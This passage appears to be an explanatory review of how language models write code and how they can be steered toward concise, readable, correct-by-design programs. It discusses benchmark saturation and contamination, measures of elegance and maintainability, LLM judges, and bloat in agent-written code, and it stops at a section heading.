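# Steering large language models to write elegant, concise and correct-by-design code

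## How language models write code and where they can be steered

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, including the text of computer programs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code, reports that these models now write a large share of new code. Much of the code they write is functionally correct, meaning that it does what the programmer asked, at least as far as the tests show. The usual complaints are that it is longer than necessary, repeats the same logic in several places, and makes it hard for newcomers to the project to find where to change anything.

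Steering is any deliberate means of changing what code a model writes. The aim is code that is short, clear and sensibly divided into parts. Where possible, it should also be correct by design, meaning that the way it is built rules out whole classes of error before anyone runs a test. Where a model can be steered depends on how it produces a program.

### One token at a time

Models work in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given all the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token it knows. Ordinary software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole program is therefore a long product:

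P(program | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

The probability of each token depends on the prompt, so an instruction at the top can affect a line written much later. Because the choice of token is partly random, the same prompt can produce quite different programs on two runs. Software can also change how tokens are chosen, for instance by excluding every token that would break the programming language's grammar.

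The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, including public code, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its predictions) so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. Public code includes excellent libraries, student exercises and abandoned experiments. The network learns what code usually looks like, so it will give a clumsy habit that many programmers share a higher probability than a better one that few know.

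Later training has other targets. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the language model writes programs, automated tests check them, and training makes the passing attempts more probable. A reward based only on tests is the same for a tidy program and a sprawling one if both pass.

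### One request through a coding agent

Early users copied code out of a chat window. Most serious work now uses a coding agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and appends the output to the text, and the model continues from the extended text. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the job is finished.

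The loop can be simple. The testing company Vals AI gives each model only a command line, which it uses to search and edit files with standard utilities. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which covers a well-known set of repair tasks, Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.09 million tokens, $1.29 and a little under ten minutes per task. The model presumably read most of those tokens rather than writing them, since most of the repairs are small. The software around the model also affects the score. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in this simple loop and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

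Agents have been dependable for only about a year. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) dates the change to November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Willison found it was the first model with which Anthropic's agent Claude Code generally got things right by default.

A real bug in Django, a popular Python toolkit for building websites, can serve as an example request. Django checks usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which is meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols from start to end. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so "anna" followed by a newline counts as a valid name. The fix is to replace `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the end. The pattern occurs twice, in one class for ASCII names and in another for names in any script.

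Suppose a programmer types "usernames can end in a newline, please fix". This request is the **prompt**, the first place to steer the model. The programmer could add "change as few lines as possible" or "keep the pattern in one place". The agent's software usually puts text from **standing instruction files** before the request. The team keeps these files alongside its code, and they contain rules for every task, such as which naming style to follow and how to run the tests.

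The agent searches for the validator, opens the file and writes a fix. It might swap `$` for `\Z` in both classes, as Django's maintainers did. It might equally leave the pattern alone and paste this method into each class:

```python
def __call__(self, value):
    if str(value).endswith("\n"):
        raise ValidationError(self.message, code=self.code)
    super().__call__(value)
```

With the import it needs, that comes to nine new lines where an edit to two existing ones would do. Both versions work.

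Next the agent checks its work. One tool for this is a test, a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the outcome with the expected one. For this request, tests would pass "anna" plus a newline to each validator and check that the validator rejects it. If the agent had repaired only the ASCII class, the test for the other class would fail.

A static analyser inspects code without running it and reports likely faults or poor style. Suppose the agent imports `ValidationError` but then uses `\Z` after all. The unused import is harmless and every test passes, but Pylint, a common Python analyser, will report it.

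Many analysers also compute cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which equals its number of decision points plus one. The method above has one `if`, so its complexity is 2. The `\Z` repair adds no functions or paths. A complexity of 2 is well below 10, a common limit, but an agent that adds a branch for every bug will eventually reach that limit.

Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing its behaviour. Here the agent could store the corrected pattern once, under a name, and have both classes refer to it. The validators would accept the same usernames as before, and anyone changing the rule later would edit only one line. Whether that is worth doing for one short line is a matter of taste, and Django's own fix left the duplicate in place.

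Failed tests, analyser reports and review comments from a person or a second model can go back into the text that the agent reads, and the loop runs again. This **feedback** is another point of intervention. Unlike a prompt, it responds to code that already exists.

A team can also run the whole request several times and **choose among the candidates**, for example by keeping the shortest patch that passes the tests. This is called best-of-n sampling when a team scores n candidates with a ranking rule and keeps the top one. It is common enough that entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard range from simple agent loops to systems that make several attempts and review them.

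None of this alters the model, so the next request starts from the same probabilities. To change those probabilities, someone has to change the model's **weights** through further training. The developer can do this, and so can anyone with enough hardware if the developer has published the weights. Training is the most laborious way to steer a model, but its effects carry over to every later request.

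### Why passing tests no longer separates the best models

For two years the standard benchmark for coding agents was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks like the username bug, taken from open-source Python projects and checked by software engineers. The model gets the bug report and the code as it stood before the bug was fixed. Its fix must then pass two sets of hidden tests, one that checks the repair and one that checks that nothing else broke.

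Vals AI reported that Claude Opus 5 led the table on 1 September 2026 with 97.00%, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.40% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.20%. Out of 500 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved three more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which solved one more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Seven models scored 95% or above. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark and no longer runs new models on it.

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. The company's engineers audited 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. One imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used a different name would crash. Other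 tests checked for work that the task hadn't requested. For example, one task described a single bug in a function, but its tests covered three.

The other problem was that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of the benchmark from memory. Bug reports and fixes from open-source projects are public, so they end up in training data. Given only the task identifier for the username bug described above, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new pattern and the exact line numbers of the change.

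Given these findings, a score of 97% looks odd. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, were faulty, and OpenAI considered them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. A model without inside knowledge should therefore score no higher than about 84%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones if Vals AI used the tests unchanged. Some of those passes may be good guesses, since `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets an annotation and a stronger model should guess better, but guessing is unlikely to explain all of them.

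Better tests would repair the benchmark, but they would not help much in judging code quality. Any sound test suite would give the two-line repair, the shared pattern and the nine pasted lines the same mark, because all three reject the bad username. This hardly mattered while models still failed often, since a model that fixed more bugs was plainly more useful. Now that nearly all the leading models pass, the tests give no grounds for preferring one model's code to another's, as Kadam argues. Older benchmarks of single short functions, such as HumanEval, reached that point earlier.

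The high scores also do not show that agents can handle any programming job. On Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which is built on private code licensed from companies, the best configuration in September, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, resolved 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks and comes from a single company, so the figure is rough, but it is far below 97%. Model developers have moved to harder tests in their announcements, including FrontierCode.

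### The leading models, and the ones in the studies

The strongest public models of December 2026 all appeared within about ten days of each other. On 9 November, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2, which is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model without some of the safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Google released Gemini 4 Carbon the next day (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026) and the cheaper Gemini 4 Neon, which it aimed at complex coding and analysis, on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out in between. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section headed "Efficient workflows with cleaner code style", so at least one developer now treats style as a selling point.

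Fable 5.2 probably writes better code than GPT-6.2 Astra, although Astra scored higher on a general test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked models on 206 hard tasks from eleven fields and put Astra first with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9%, but they called Astra bad at software engineering. The previous versions showed a similar split. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the research institute Epoch AI's general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, noted that the new Astra was scoring a little below Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks.

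A lot of everyday code comes from smaller models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic recommends its cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most tasks and Fable 5.2 for the hardest. Even the top models still fall short of a competent colleague in at least one workplace. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for its employees.

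Hardly any research on code quality has caught up with these models, because studies take months and most of them tested systems that their developers have since replaced, sometimes more than once. In Kadam's extreme example, a technique's success on GPT-3.5 in 2023 is weak evidence of its value for a reasoning model in 2026. Results can change a lot even within a year. In the same bare loop at Vals AI, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 118 of the 500 tasks and Claude Opus 5 failed 15, though memory may account for part of that improvement. A measurement of how bloated or tangled a model's code is therefore applies only to that model at that date. The benefit of a steering method can also change as models improve, because Kadam found that weaker models gain more from such methods in absolute terms than stronger ones do.

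## What makes a program elegant, and how far elegance can be measured

To measure how elegant a model's code is, we first need to define elegance. Mathematics has an exact definition based on length alone, but programmers use the word more loosely, for a quality that depends on the reader as well as the code.

### The shortest program that does the job

Chaitin (2006), in *The Halting Probability Omega*, calls a program elegant if no program in the same language with fewer bits produces the same output. Every task that a program can do has at least one elegant program, because some program that does it must be the shortest. Several programs can tie for shortest, as Chaitin points out in *Epistemology as Information Theory*.

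Chaitin's definition of an elegant program comes from thinking about scientific theories. He treats a theory as a program whose output is the observed data. A program that lists the data always exists and explains nothing, so a theory is worth having only if it is much shorter than the data. The best theory is then the elegant program, the shortest one that outputs the data.

Writing a shorter program with the same output is enough to show that a program isn't elegant, but Chaitin found a limit on proving that a program is elegant. The limit applies to formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules from which a computer can derive theorems. Chaitin measures the complexity of a formal system, N, as the size in bits of the smallest program that generates all its theorems. If the system proves only true statements, it cannot prove that any program longer than N + c bits is elegant, where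 c is a constant.

The proof uses a program P that does the following:

1. Generate the theorems of the system one at a time.
2. Discard every theorem except those stating that some particular program is elegant.
3. Stop at the first such theorem about a program longer than P itself, and call that program Q.
4. Run Q, and give Q's output as P's own.

P needs N bits to generate the theorems and c bits for everything else, so it is N + c bits long. Suppose P finds a proof that a longer program, Q, is elegant. P then has the same output as Q and is shorter, so Q is not elegant, which is a contradiction if the system proves only true statements. The search must therefore run forever, so the system cannot prove that any program longer than P is elegant.

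Trying out all the shorter programs doesn't get around this. Some of them never stop, and no general method can tell which.

The limit is low by the standards of real software. A program that checks proofs from the usual axioms of mathematics needs only a few hundred lines, so nobody will prove from those axioms that a word processor is as short as possible. Steering a model only requires comparing one version of a program with another, which doesn't depend on such a proof.

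### Why the shortest program is rarely the clearest

In code golf, programmers compete to solve a task in the fewest characters. This Python function is 72 characters long and gives the day of the week for a date, with 0 for Sunday and 6 for Saturday:

```python
def f(y,m,d):y-=m<3;return(y+y//4-y//100+y//400+b"-bed=pen+mad."[m]+d)%7
```

The string in the middle is a lookup table in disguise. Python stores each character as a number, and the remainder after dividing that number by 7 is the shift in weekday for one month. For February the character is "e", which Python stores as 101, and the remainder is 3. Here is the same calculation written for a reader:

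```python
MONTH_OFFSETS = [0, 3, 2, 5, 0, 3, 5, 1, 4, 6, 2, 4]

def day_of_week(year, month, day):
    if month < 3:
        year -= 1
    leap_days = year // 4 - year // 100 + year // 400
    return (year + leap_days + MONTH_OFFSETS[month - 1] + day) % 7
```

It is more than three times as long, and most programmers would much rather maintain it. In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) showed five developers a well-known program that hides the month table in a string in this way. All five gave it the lowest possible mark for readability, 1 out of 5, but four established models that estimate readability from a program's text ranked it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles.

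Code is harder to read when the reader can't predict what comes next. Wang and Barr measure this unpredictability with a language model's own probabilities. If the model gave a token probability p, the token carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so a token with probability 1/2 carries one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 carries ten. In an example from a small coding model, a variable name that suited its context carried fewer bits than a vague, misleading or scrambled one. Golfed code uses fewer characters, but it probably has more surprise per character.

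Code length matters to readers, but only moderately. Wang and Barr compared the number of statements and declarations with human readability ratings on six sets of code. The average correlation was −0.36, where −1 or 1 means that one ranking fully determines the other and 0 means no relation. Longer code tended to get worse ratings, but there were many exceptions.

A call to Python's standard library, `date(year, month, day).isoweekday() % 7`, also computes the day of the week, and it is both clear and shorter than the golfed function. The library already contains the calendar arithmetic, so programmers can use it without writing or reading it.

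### What programmers mean by the word

In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Edsger Dijkstra criticized what is now called code golf. He described programmers who put one-line programs on each other's desks and asked "Can you code this in less symbols?", a question he thought had no conceptual relevance. He argued that competent programmers avoid clever tricks because they know how little a human mind can hold at once. In an essay in *Selected Writings on Computing* (1982), he equated what mathematicians call elegance with simplicity and clarity, and said that these decide whether a program succeeds.

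Tony Hoare, who invented quicksort, connected simplicity with correctness in his Turing lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (1981). He said a designer can make a program so simple that it obviously has no faults, or so complicated that any faults are hard to see, and he considered the first much harder. A reader can check the simple program by reading it, but has to rely on tests for the complicated one.

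Both men were mostly thinking of programs that one person could understand whole. John Ousterhout's *A Philosophy of Software Design* (2018) deals with systems too large for that. Ousterhout divides each module, or part of a program, into an interface, which its users have to know, and an implementation, which they can ignore. A deep module does a lot of work behind a simple interface. His main example is Unix file access, which has five basic calls to open, read, write, move through and close a file. Behind them is a great deal of code for disks, permissions and caching. A shallow module hides almost nothing. One example is a method called `addNullValueForAttribute`, which has a single line that stores an empty value and takes more typing to call than doing the job directly.

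On this point Ousterhout disagrees with Robert Martin's *Clean Code* (2008), which advises programmers to keep functions very short. Splitting one clear function into ten tiny ones makes each piece simpler, but the reader then has to learn ten names and work out how the pieces fit together. Code written Martin's way tends to do better in analysers, because splitting functions up is the easiest way to meet a limit on complexity per function.

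On these accounts, a program is more elegant the less a person has to know to use or change it safely. Short code can fail that standard, as the golfed function does, and so can tidy code. The nine pasted lines in the Django example are neat and simple, but they contain the same rule twice and work around the faulty pattern. The two-line repair is more elegant because it fixes the pattern and gives the next reader nothing new to learn.

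### Counting shared code once

The library call suggests a better way to count length. The description length of a set of programs is the length of the code they share plus the length of the programs that use it:

description length = shared code + all the programs that use it

Statisticians choose between models in a similar way. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, they pick the model that minimizes the sum of its own length and the length of the data encoded using it.

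If three 30-line programs have 20 lines in common, a programmer can move those lines into a function, which takes 21 lines including the line that names it. Each program keeps its own 10 lines and gains one to call the function, so the three programs take 33 lines. Including the function, the total falls from 90 lines to 54.

If two 30-line programs share only a 2-line fragment, moving it into a function increases the total from 60 lines to 61, because the function takes 3 lines and each program shrinks to 29. An agent that moves every repeated fragment into its own function can therefore make a codebase longer.

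More generally, suppose that n programs have k lines in common and that the function's first line and each call take one line apiece. Sharing removes all but one of the copies and adds n calls and one first line, so the saving in lines is

(n − 1) × k − (n + 1)

When two programs have 3 lines in common, sharing those lines doesn't change the total length of the code; sharing 4 or more shortens it. With three programs, sharing 3 lines is enough to shorten the code. With ten, sharing even a 2-line fragment saves 7 lines, so code that looks too small to share early in a project may be worth sharing later, as more programs use it.

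A small difference in length shouldn't decide whether to remove duplication. Storing the Django username pattern once turns two lines into three but makes later changes easier. Shorter code can also be harder to change. If one program charges a 5% fee for late payment and another charges 5% for changing currency, a shared function would reduce the total code. But the two rules are unrelated, so as soon as one fee changes, somebody has to split the function or add an option to it.

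Description length also has the weakness that golfing lowers it, as it does every count of length. It works best for comparing programs that people can already read, and only if they all do the same job.

### Maintainability scores and issue counts

Most established measures are calculated on one function or file at a time, so they miss logic that a model has repeated elsewhere. SlopCodeBench, a newer benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, is an exception. Its verbosity score includes duplicated lines, and its structural erosion score measures how concentrated complexity is in functions that are already complex.

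One of the best-known older measures is the maintainability index. Oman and Hagemeister proposed it in 1992, using large Hewlett-Packard projects to set its constants. Microsoft built a simplified version into its Visual Studio programming tool in 2011, and *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) gives the formula:

index = max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln HV − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln LoC) × 100/171)

LoC is the number of lines, CC is cyclomatic complexity, and HV is the Halstead volume, which grows with the number and variety of symbols in the code. Microsoft colours scores from 20 to 100 green.

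Size dominates this formula. Doubling both the lines and the Halstead volume lowers the score by almost 9 points, about as much as adding 60 independent paths. The formula ignores whether the code does anything, so training a model to raise the index alone would reward empty programs. Kadam cites an experiment by Islam and colleagues in which effectively empty output scored 100%, with no structural faults reported.

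Comments can also distort the index. The 1992 version included the percentage of comments, which Microsoft dropped, but Radon, a popular Python tool, still raises the score for them. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) ran Radon on 65,663 programs that 73 models had written for contest-style problems. On the easy problems, correct programs from the mid-2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were similar in complexity and averaged 12.6 and 12.8 lines of code. Gemini still averaged 81 on the index and DeepSeek 65, probably because Gemini wrote 11.9 lines of comments per program and DeepSeek wrote 0.02, though so many comments are hardly a sign of elegance in a short contest solution.

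Counting the issues an analyser reports has a different problem, because the count depends on program length. In the same study, Pylint found 5.2 issues per correct program from Qwen3-235B-A22B on easy problems and 13.9 on hard ones, which suggests that the code got worse. But the number of issues per 100 lines fell from 46 to 34. Neither measure is safe to optimise, because a raw count penalises code that the task needs, while a rate improves when a model pads its program with harmless lines.

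Comparisons of program length should include only programs that work. Huang and colleagues found that programs that failed the tests were shorter on average than those that passed, possibly because some were incomplete.

Complexity measures partly reflect how hard code is to understand. Kadam describes a meta-analysis of cognitive complexity, a measure that gives nested branches more weight than cyclomatic complexity does. Across about 24,000 ratings of 427 pieces of code, it correlated with how long people took to understand the code and how hard they found it, but the results were mixed on whether they understood it correctly. In a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions, complexity measures did little to distinguish the two once the researchers controlled for size.

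### Human raters and LLM judges

Researchers usually check an automatic measure against human ratings, but people disagree about readability. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) cites earlier studies in which individual ratings correlated with the average rating at only about 0.5. Individual developers may also be inconsistent, since *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* found that up to a third of the evaluations in existing collections of readability ratings were self-contradictory.

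An LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of a language model, is far cheaper than a panel of engineers. It is uncertain whether it measures the same thing, because studies have reached very different results. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) presents a test of such judges with more than 1.4 million evaluations. According to Kadam, the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 in Java and 0.02 in Python, which is practically no relation. In 2026, the scores of Kadam's own judge, Claude Opus 5.5, correlated at 0.67 with three software engineers' ratings of 114 of the same programs.

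Better models can't fully explain this. In autumn 2026, Wang and Barr gave GPT-6.1 Sol one prompt and six sets of human-rated code. The correlation between its ratings and the human ones ranged from 0.21 on one set to 0.76 on another. The model and prompt were the same each time, so the difference must come from the code or from how people rated it.

Careless raters do not fully explain the low scores either. GPT-6.1 Sol's worst result came on a set in which each rating was the average of 121 people's marks, so individual whims should mostly have cancelled out. Wang and Barr's own model is a simple weighted sum of 11 measurements, such as operators per line and how surprising new names are. It reached 0.67 on the same set without training on those ratings, although Wang and Barr had used the set to help choose the measurements. The raters evidently shared some standard that GPT-6.1 Sol did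 not apply.

For example, people gave one three-statement snippet from that set an average of 2.6 out of 5, which put it among the least readable. GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 18 out of 20. The model identified several real problems, namely a variable called only `p`, unexplained numbers and true-or-false values, and a long final call, but gave them very little weight.

Judges do much better when the difference in quality is large. Wang and Barr damaged code from well-known projects in 13 ways, such as scrambling names or inserting unrelated code. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the damaged version a lower score in 95.5% of Java cases and 92.7% of Python cases. Kadam's sample probably also contained large differences, because it mixed the output of many steering methods and four models, from the fairly weak gpt-oss-120b to Claude Opus 5.5. A wide spread of quality makes it easier for any two graders to agree on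 a ranking.

Kadam also left less room for misunderstanding. The main human ratings used a five-point scale with a written description of the levels, and the judge's scoring corrected for length, since language models tend to favour longer answers. The ratings of the first two people to assess the programs correlated with each other at 0.66. The three engineers' ratings correlated at 0.62 with the average of those two raters and at 0.67 with the judge. The judge therefore agreed with the engineers about as well as their colleagues did, which is as much as one could reasonably expect. However, all the human ratings except Kadam's own came from engineers at Kadam's company, who may share habits that outsiders don't.

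The gap between 0.02 and 0.67 therefore probably comes from a combination of a clearer question, a wider range of quality and a newer judge. No study has varied these one at a time, so we can only guess how much each contributes. A team that wants to use an LLM judge should first compare the judge's ratings with its own engineers' ratings of its own code, because a good correlation found elsewhere may not hold there.

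A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which quality it is grading. *DevBench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.81 between Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and averaged human scores on 450 pieces of code, but the scores were for relevance and helpfulness, not readability. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares a judge with a human who did not know the study's hypotheses, using 20 pairs of programs. Each pair contained the raw output of a decompiler, which reconstructs source code from a compiled program, and a version that a language model had cleaned up. The judge's and human's ratings correlated at 0.91 on how useful the comments were and 0.84 on naming, but only 0.37 on the clarity of the structure.

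That last figure is discouraging, since structure is most of what Dijkstra, Hoare and Ousterhout cared about. But it comes from a single human rater, who saw little difference in structure between the raw and cleaned-up versions, which left little for the judge to agree with. The judge and the human largely agreed on which version of each pair was better overall, but the judge's scores showed an improvement 2.8 times as large as the human's. Even a judge that picks the better program can therefore greatly overstate how much a steering method has helped.

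## Concision: bloat and boilerplate in generated programs

Bloat is code that a programmer could delete without losing required behaviour or making the program harder to understand. Much of it is boilerplate, routine code repeated with little change, such as the same error handling around every database call. Some boilerplate is unavoidable because a language or library requires it.

Programmers' complaints about generated code mostly concern five kinds of bloat:

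- Needless error handling guards against a failure that can't happen, or catches a real failure and carries on as if all were well.
- An abstraction with one user is a helper function, class or layer of settings that serves only one piece of code and doesn't make it clearer.
- Dead code never runs, or works out a result that the program never uses.
- Redundant comments say in English what the next line already says in code.
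- Unrequested features are options or behaviour that nobody asked for.

### What programmers have seen

In January 2026, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents overcomplicated code, added too many abstractions and left dead code behind. An agent might write a clumsy solution of more than 1,000 lines, then immediately cut it to 100 when Karpathy asked, "couldn't you just do this instead?" The model could evidently write the short version, which is promising for steering, but a few simple instructions hadn't fixed the problem. Karpathy still thought agents were a huge improvement overall.

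*one week with claude code* (jmmv.dev, 2026) describes reviewing pull requests, or proposed changes, that colleagues had produced with AI during part of 2025. The pull requests contained unnecessary features, duplicated code, poor abstractions, useless comments and "change-detector" tests, which fail whenever someone edits the code, even if the edit breaks nothing.

Brasil (2026), in *When I reject AI code even if it works*, lists reasons to throw away an agent's work, including a diff that is bigger than the problem and abstractions added before anyone has shown a need for them. Brasil usually rejects everything and starts again, and the second session goes better with the same model because Brasil understands the problem by then. Some bloat therefore probably comes from vague requests that don't specify how much the programmer wants.

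Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (2026) describes a similar case. Jochen Lillich, who runs the site, was building a small web application called Greenhouse with a coding agent. In August, after connecting Greenhouse to the streaming service Twitch, the agent proposed a follow-up task to make the connection more resilient. Its plan included a "safe cleanup tombstone" and "independent EventSub operation fencing". Lillich didn't understand any of this but approved it anyway.

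The first attempt took hours, and a separate agent that reviewed the result found too many flaws to salvage it. Lillich then told the agent to work in smaller steps, and a few hours later it had produced a lot of new code with tests. It covered every situation Twitch and Greenhouse could conceivably get into, including one where Twitch issued an access token and Greenhouse failed to store it. Lillich asked for a review of whether the code was worth maintaining. The answer was no, so a day's work was wasted.

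Unlike a check for an impossible value, the code from Lillich's agent guarded against failures that could happen. It might well be justified in a payment system, but a small website can ask its user to connect to Twitch again. The agent said that its technical vocabulary had drawn it towards an elaborate design. Models' explanations of their own mistakes are unreliable, but this one is plausible because the plan read like the design of a much larger system.

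In November, Merz complained in *AI usage generates a fragile codebase* (2026) about agents writing two or three helper functions where one would do and testing trivial getters and setters. Merz also thought they took avoiding repetition too far, which made code harder to follow. Before leaving Meta in May, Merz saw one of the team's best programmers try to merge JavaScript that changed an element's appearance under the mouse, which CSS's built-in `:hover` selector can do.

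These accounts show what bloat looks like but not how common it is, because people are more likely to write about an agent that wasted their time than about one that produced a tidy patch. Brasil, Lillich and Merz don't name the model they used, so their complaints may not apply to the strongest models.

### One function, bloated and concise

Suppose an online shop needs a function that returns the average order total for a day, or 0 if there were no orders. Here is a bloated version, which is the author's own example and not a model's output:

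```python
def _safe_divide(numerator, denominator):
    if denominator == 0:
        return 0
    return numerator / denominator

def average_order(totals, decimals=None):
    # Return 0 if totals is None
    if totals is None:
        return 0
    # Return 0 if there are no totals
    if len(totals) == 0:
        return 0
    try:
        # Divide the sum by the number of orders
        average = _safe_divide(sum(totals), len(totals))
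    except TypeError:
        return 0
    # Round the average if decimals is given
    if decimals is not None:
        average = round(average, decimals)
    return average
```

This concise version, also the author's own, does what the shop asked for:

```python
def average_order(totals):
    if len(totals) == 0:
        return 0
    return sum(totals) / len(totals)
```

Excluding blank lines, the bloated version has 20 lines and the concise one has 4. The bloated version has a cyclomatic complexity of 7 (2 for the helper and 5 for the main function, counting the `except` as a decision point), and the concise version has 2. Both would pass tests for an ordinary day and a day without orders.

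The check for an empty list has to stay, because without it the function would divide by zero on a day with no orders. In the bloated version, that check also makes the zero handling in `_safe_divide` dead code, because the list has at least one order by the time the program calls the helper.

The `except` and the check for `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, add length and hide errors. If the shop's software fails to load the orders and passes `None`, the bloated function returns 0. It does the same if one total arrives as the text "19.99" instead of a number. In both cases the owner sees a day without sales, while the concise version would stop with an error.

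A careful engineer might still want to check the totals, for instance if staff enter them by hand in a spreadsheet. That check belongs where the data enters the program, and it should report the bad value, not replace it with 0. Anyone who needs a rounded figure can call `round` on the result instead of using the `decimals` option.

Code can be too concise. Many Python programmers would shorten `len(totals) == 0` to `not totals`, but the shorter condition is also true when `totals` is `None`, so a failure to load the orders would once again look like a day without sales.

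### Why studies disagree about length

Most studies that compare generated code with human code have found that the generated code is shorter, despite frequent complaints about bloat.

Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, gave Python exercises to seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short problems, the correct programs typically had fewer lines than the reference solutions but slightly higher cyclomatic complexity. Claude 3's programs tended to be shorter and simpler, probably because they called library functions instead of writing out the logic. The reference solutions averaged only 11.3 lines, which left little room for bloat.

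*Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* (2025) used the same problems to build a catalogue of faults with 5 categories and 19 subcategories. Two researchers labelled 492 programs from three small open models, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma. Most of the programs were wrong. About 36% had no meaningful logic or met none of the requirements, and another 30% met only some. The most common form of bloat was an unnecessary `else`, found in 17.5% of programs, while only 2.4% contained duplicated code and 1.2% repetitive comments. The 58 respondents to a follow-up survey thought duplication was more important to fix than an unnecessary `else`, but they were more concerned about faulty logic than either.

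*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) was the largest comparison of that year, covering more than 500,000 functions. It compared Python and Java functions from 16,928 GitHub projects with versions that GPT-3.5 (as of April 2023), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote from the functions' descriptions. The models' functions were 6.75 lines shorter on average, and generally simpler but more repetitive. DeepSeek-Coder's Java code also contained print statements of the kind that programmers use for debugging and then delete. The analyser flagged 37,986 of them in about 222,000 functions.

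Pylint also found 213,264 unused arguments in Qwen's 285,249 Python functions. This count is a poor measure of bloat because the models didn't choose the arguments. The researchers had given Qwen and DeepSeek-Coder each function's first line, arguments included. If the original function needed an argument that the model's version ignored, the model probably left something out.

Two studies from 2026 also found generated code to be compact. According to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, every model tested wrote functions with about half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity of human ones, in Python, Java and C. *PROBE* found generated solutions generally shorter and simpler than human ones, except in Python.

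The mismatch with programmers' experience arises partly because some comparisons include failed programs, which Huang and colleagues found tend to be short. *ScenEval* (2024) reports that generated programs were on average more than 14 lines shorter than the reference solutions, but that the correct ones tended to be longer and more complex than the references. Cotroneo and colleagues never ran their half a million functions, so nobody knows how many worked. Failed programs can't explain the whole mismatch, since Dou and colleagues counted only correct programs and still found them shorter.

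The choice of human code also affects the comparison. Functions from established projects often contain years of fixes for odd cases that their descriptions don't mention. A model given only the description isn't told about those cases, so its code may look concise because it does less. The analyser also gave Cotroneo and colleagues' human Java functions 15,435 warnings for too many paths, which suggests that they were not especially concise. Reference solutions to exercises are a stricter standard, because the human and the model start from the same problem.

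Task size probably matters too. A request for one short function leaves little room for extra layers and settings, whereas Lillich's agent had a whole subsystem to design. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, reported that agents attempting to rewrite it had turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust, an increase of 84% (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is the only comparison for a really large job, and it is rough because Rust and C don't take the same number of lines for the same work and nobody has written a Rust version by hand.

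Most of these studies measured one function at a time, so they would miss a model that spread a simple job across too many functions. The software company Sonar has published figures that suggest newer models do this.

### Newer models write more code for the same tasks

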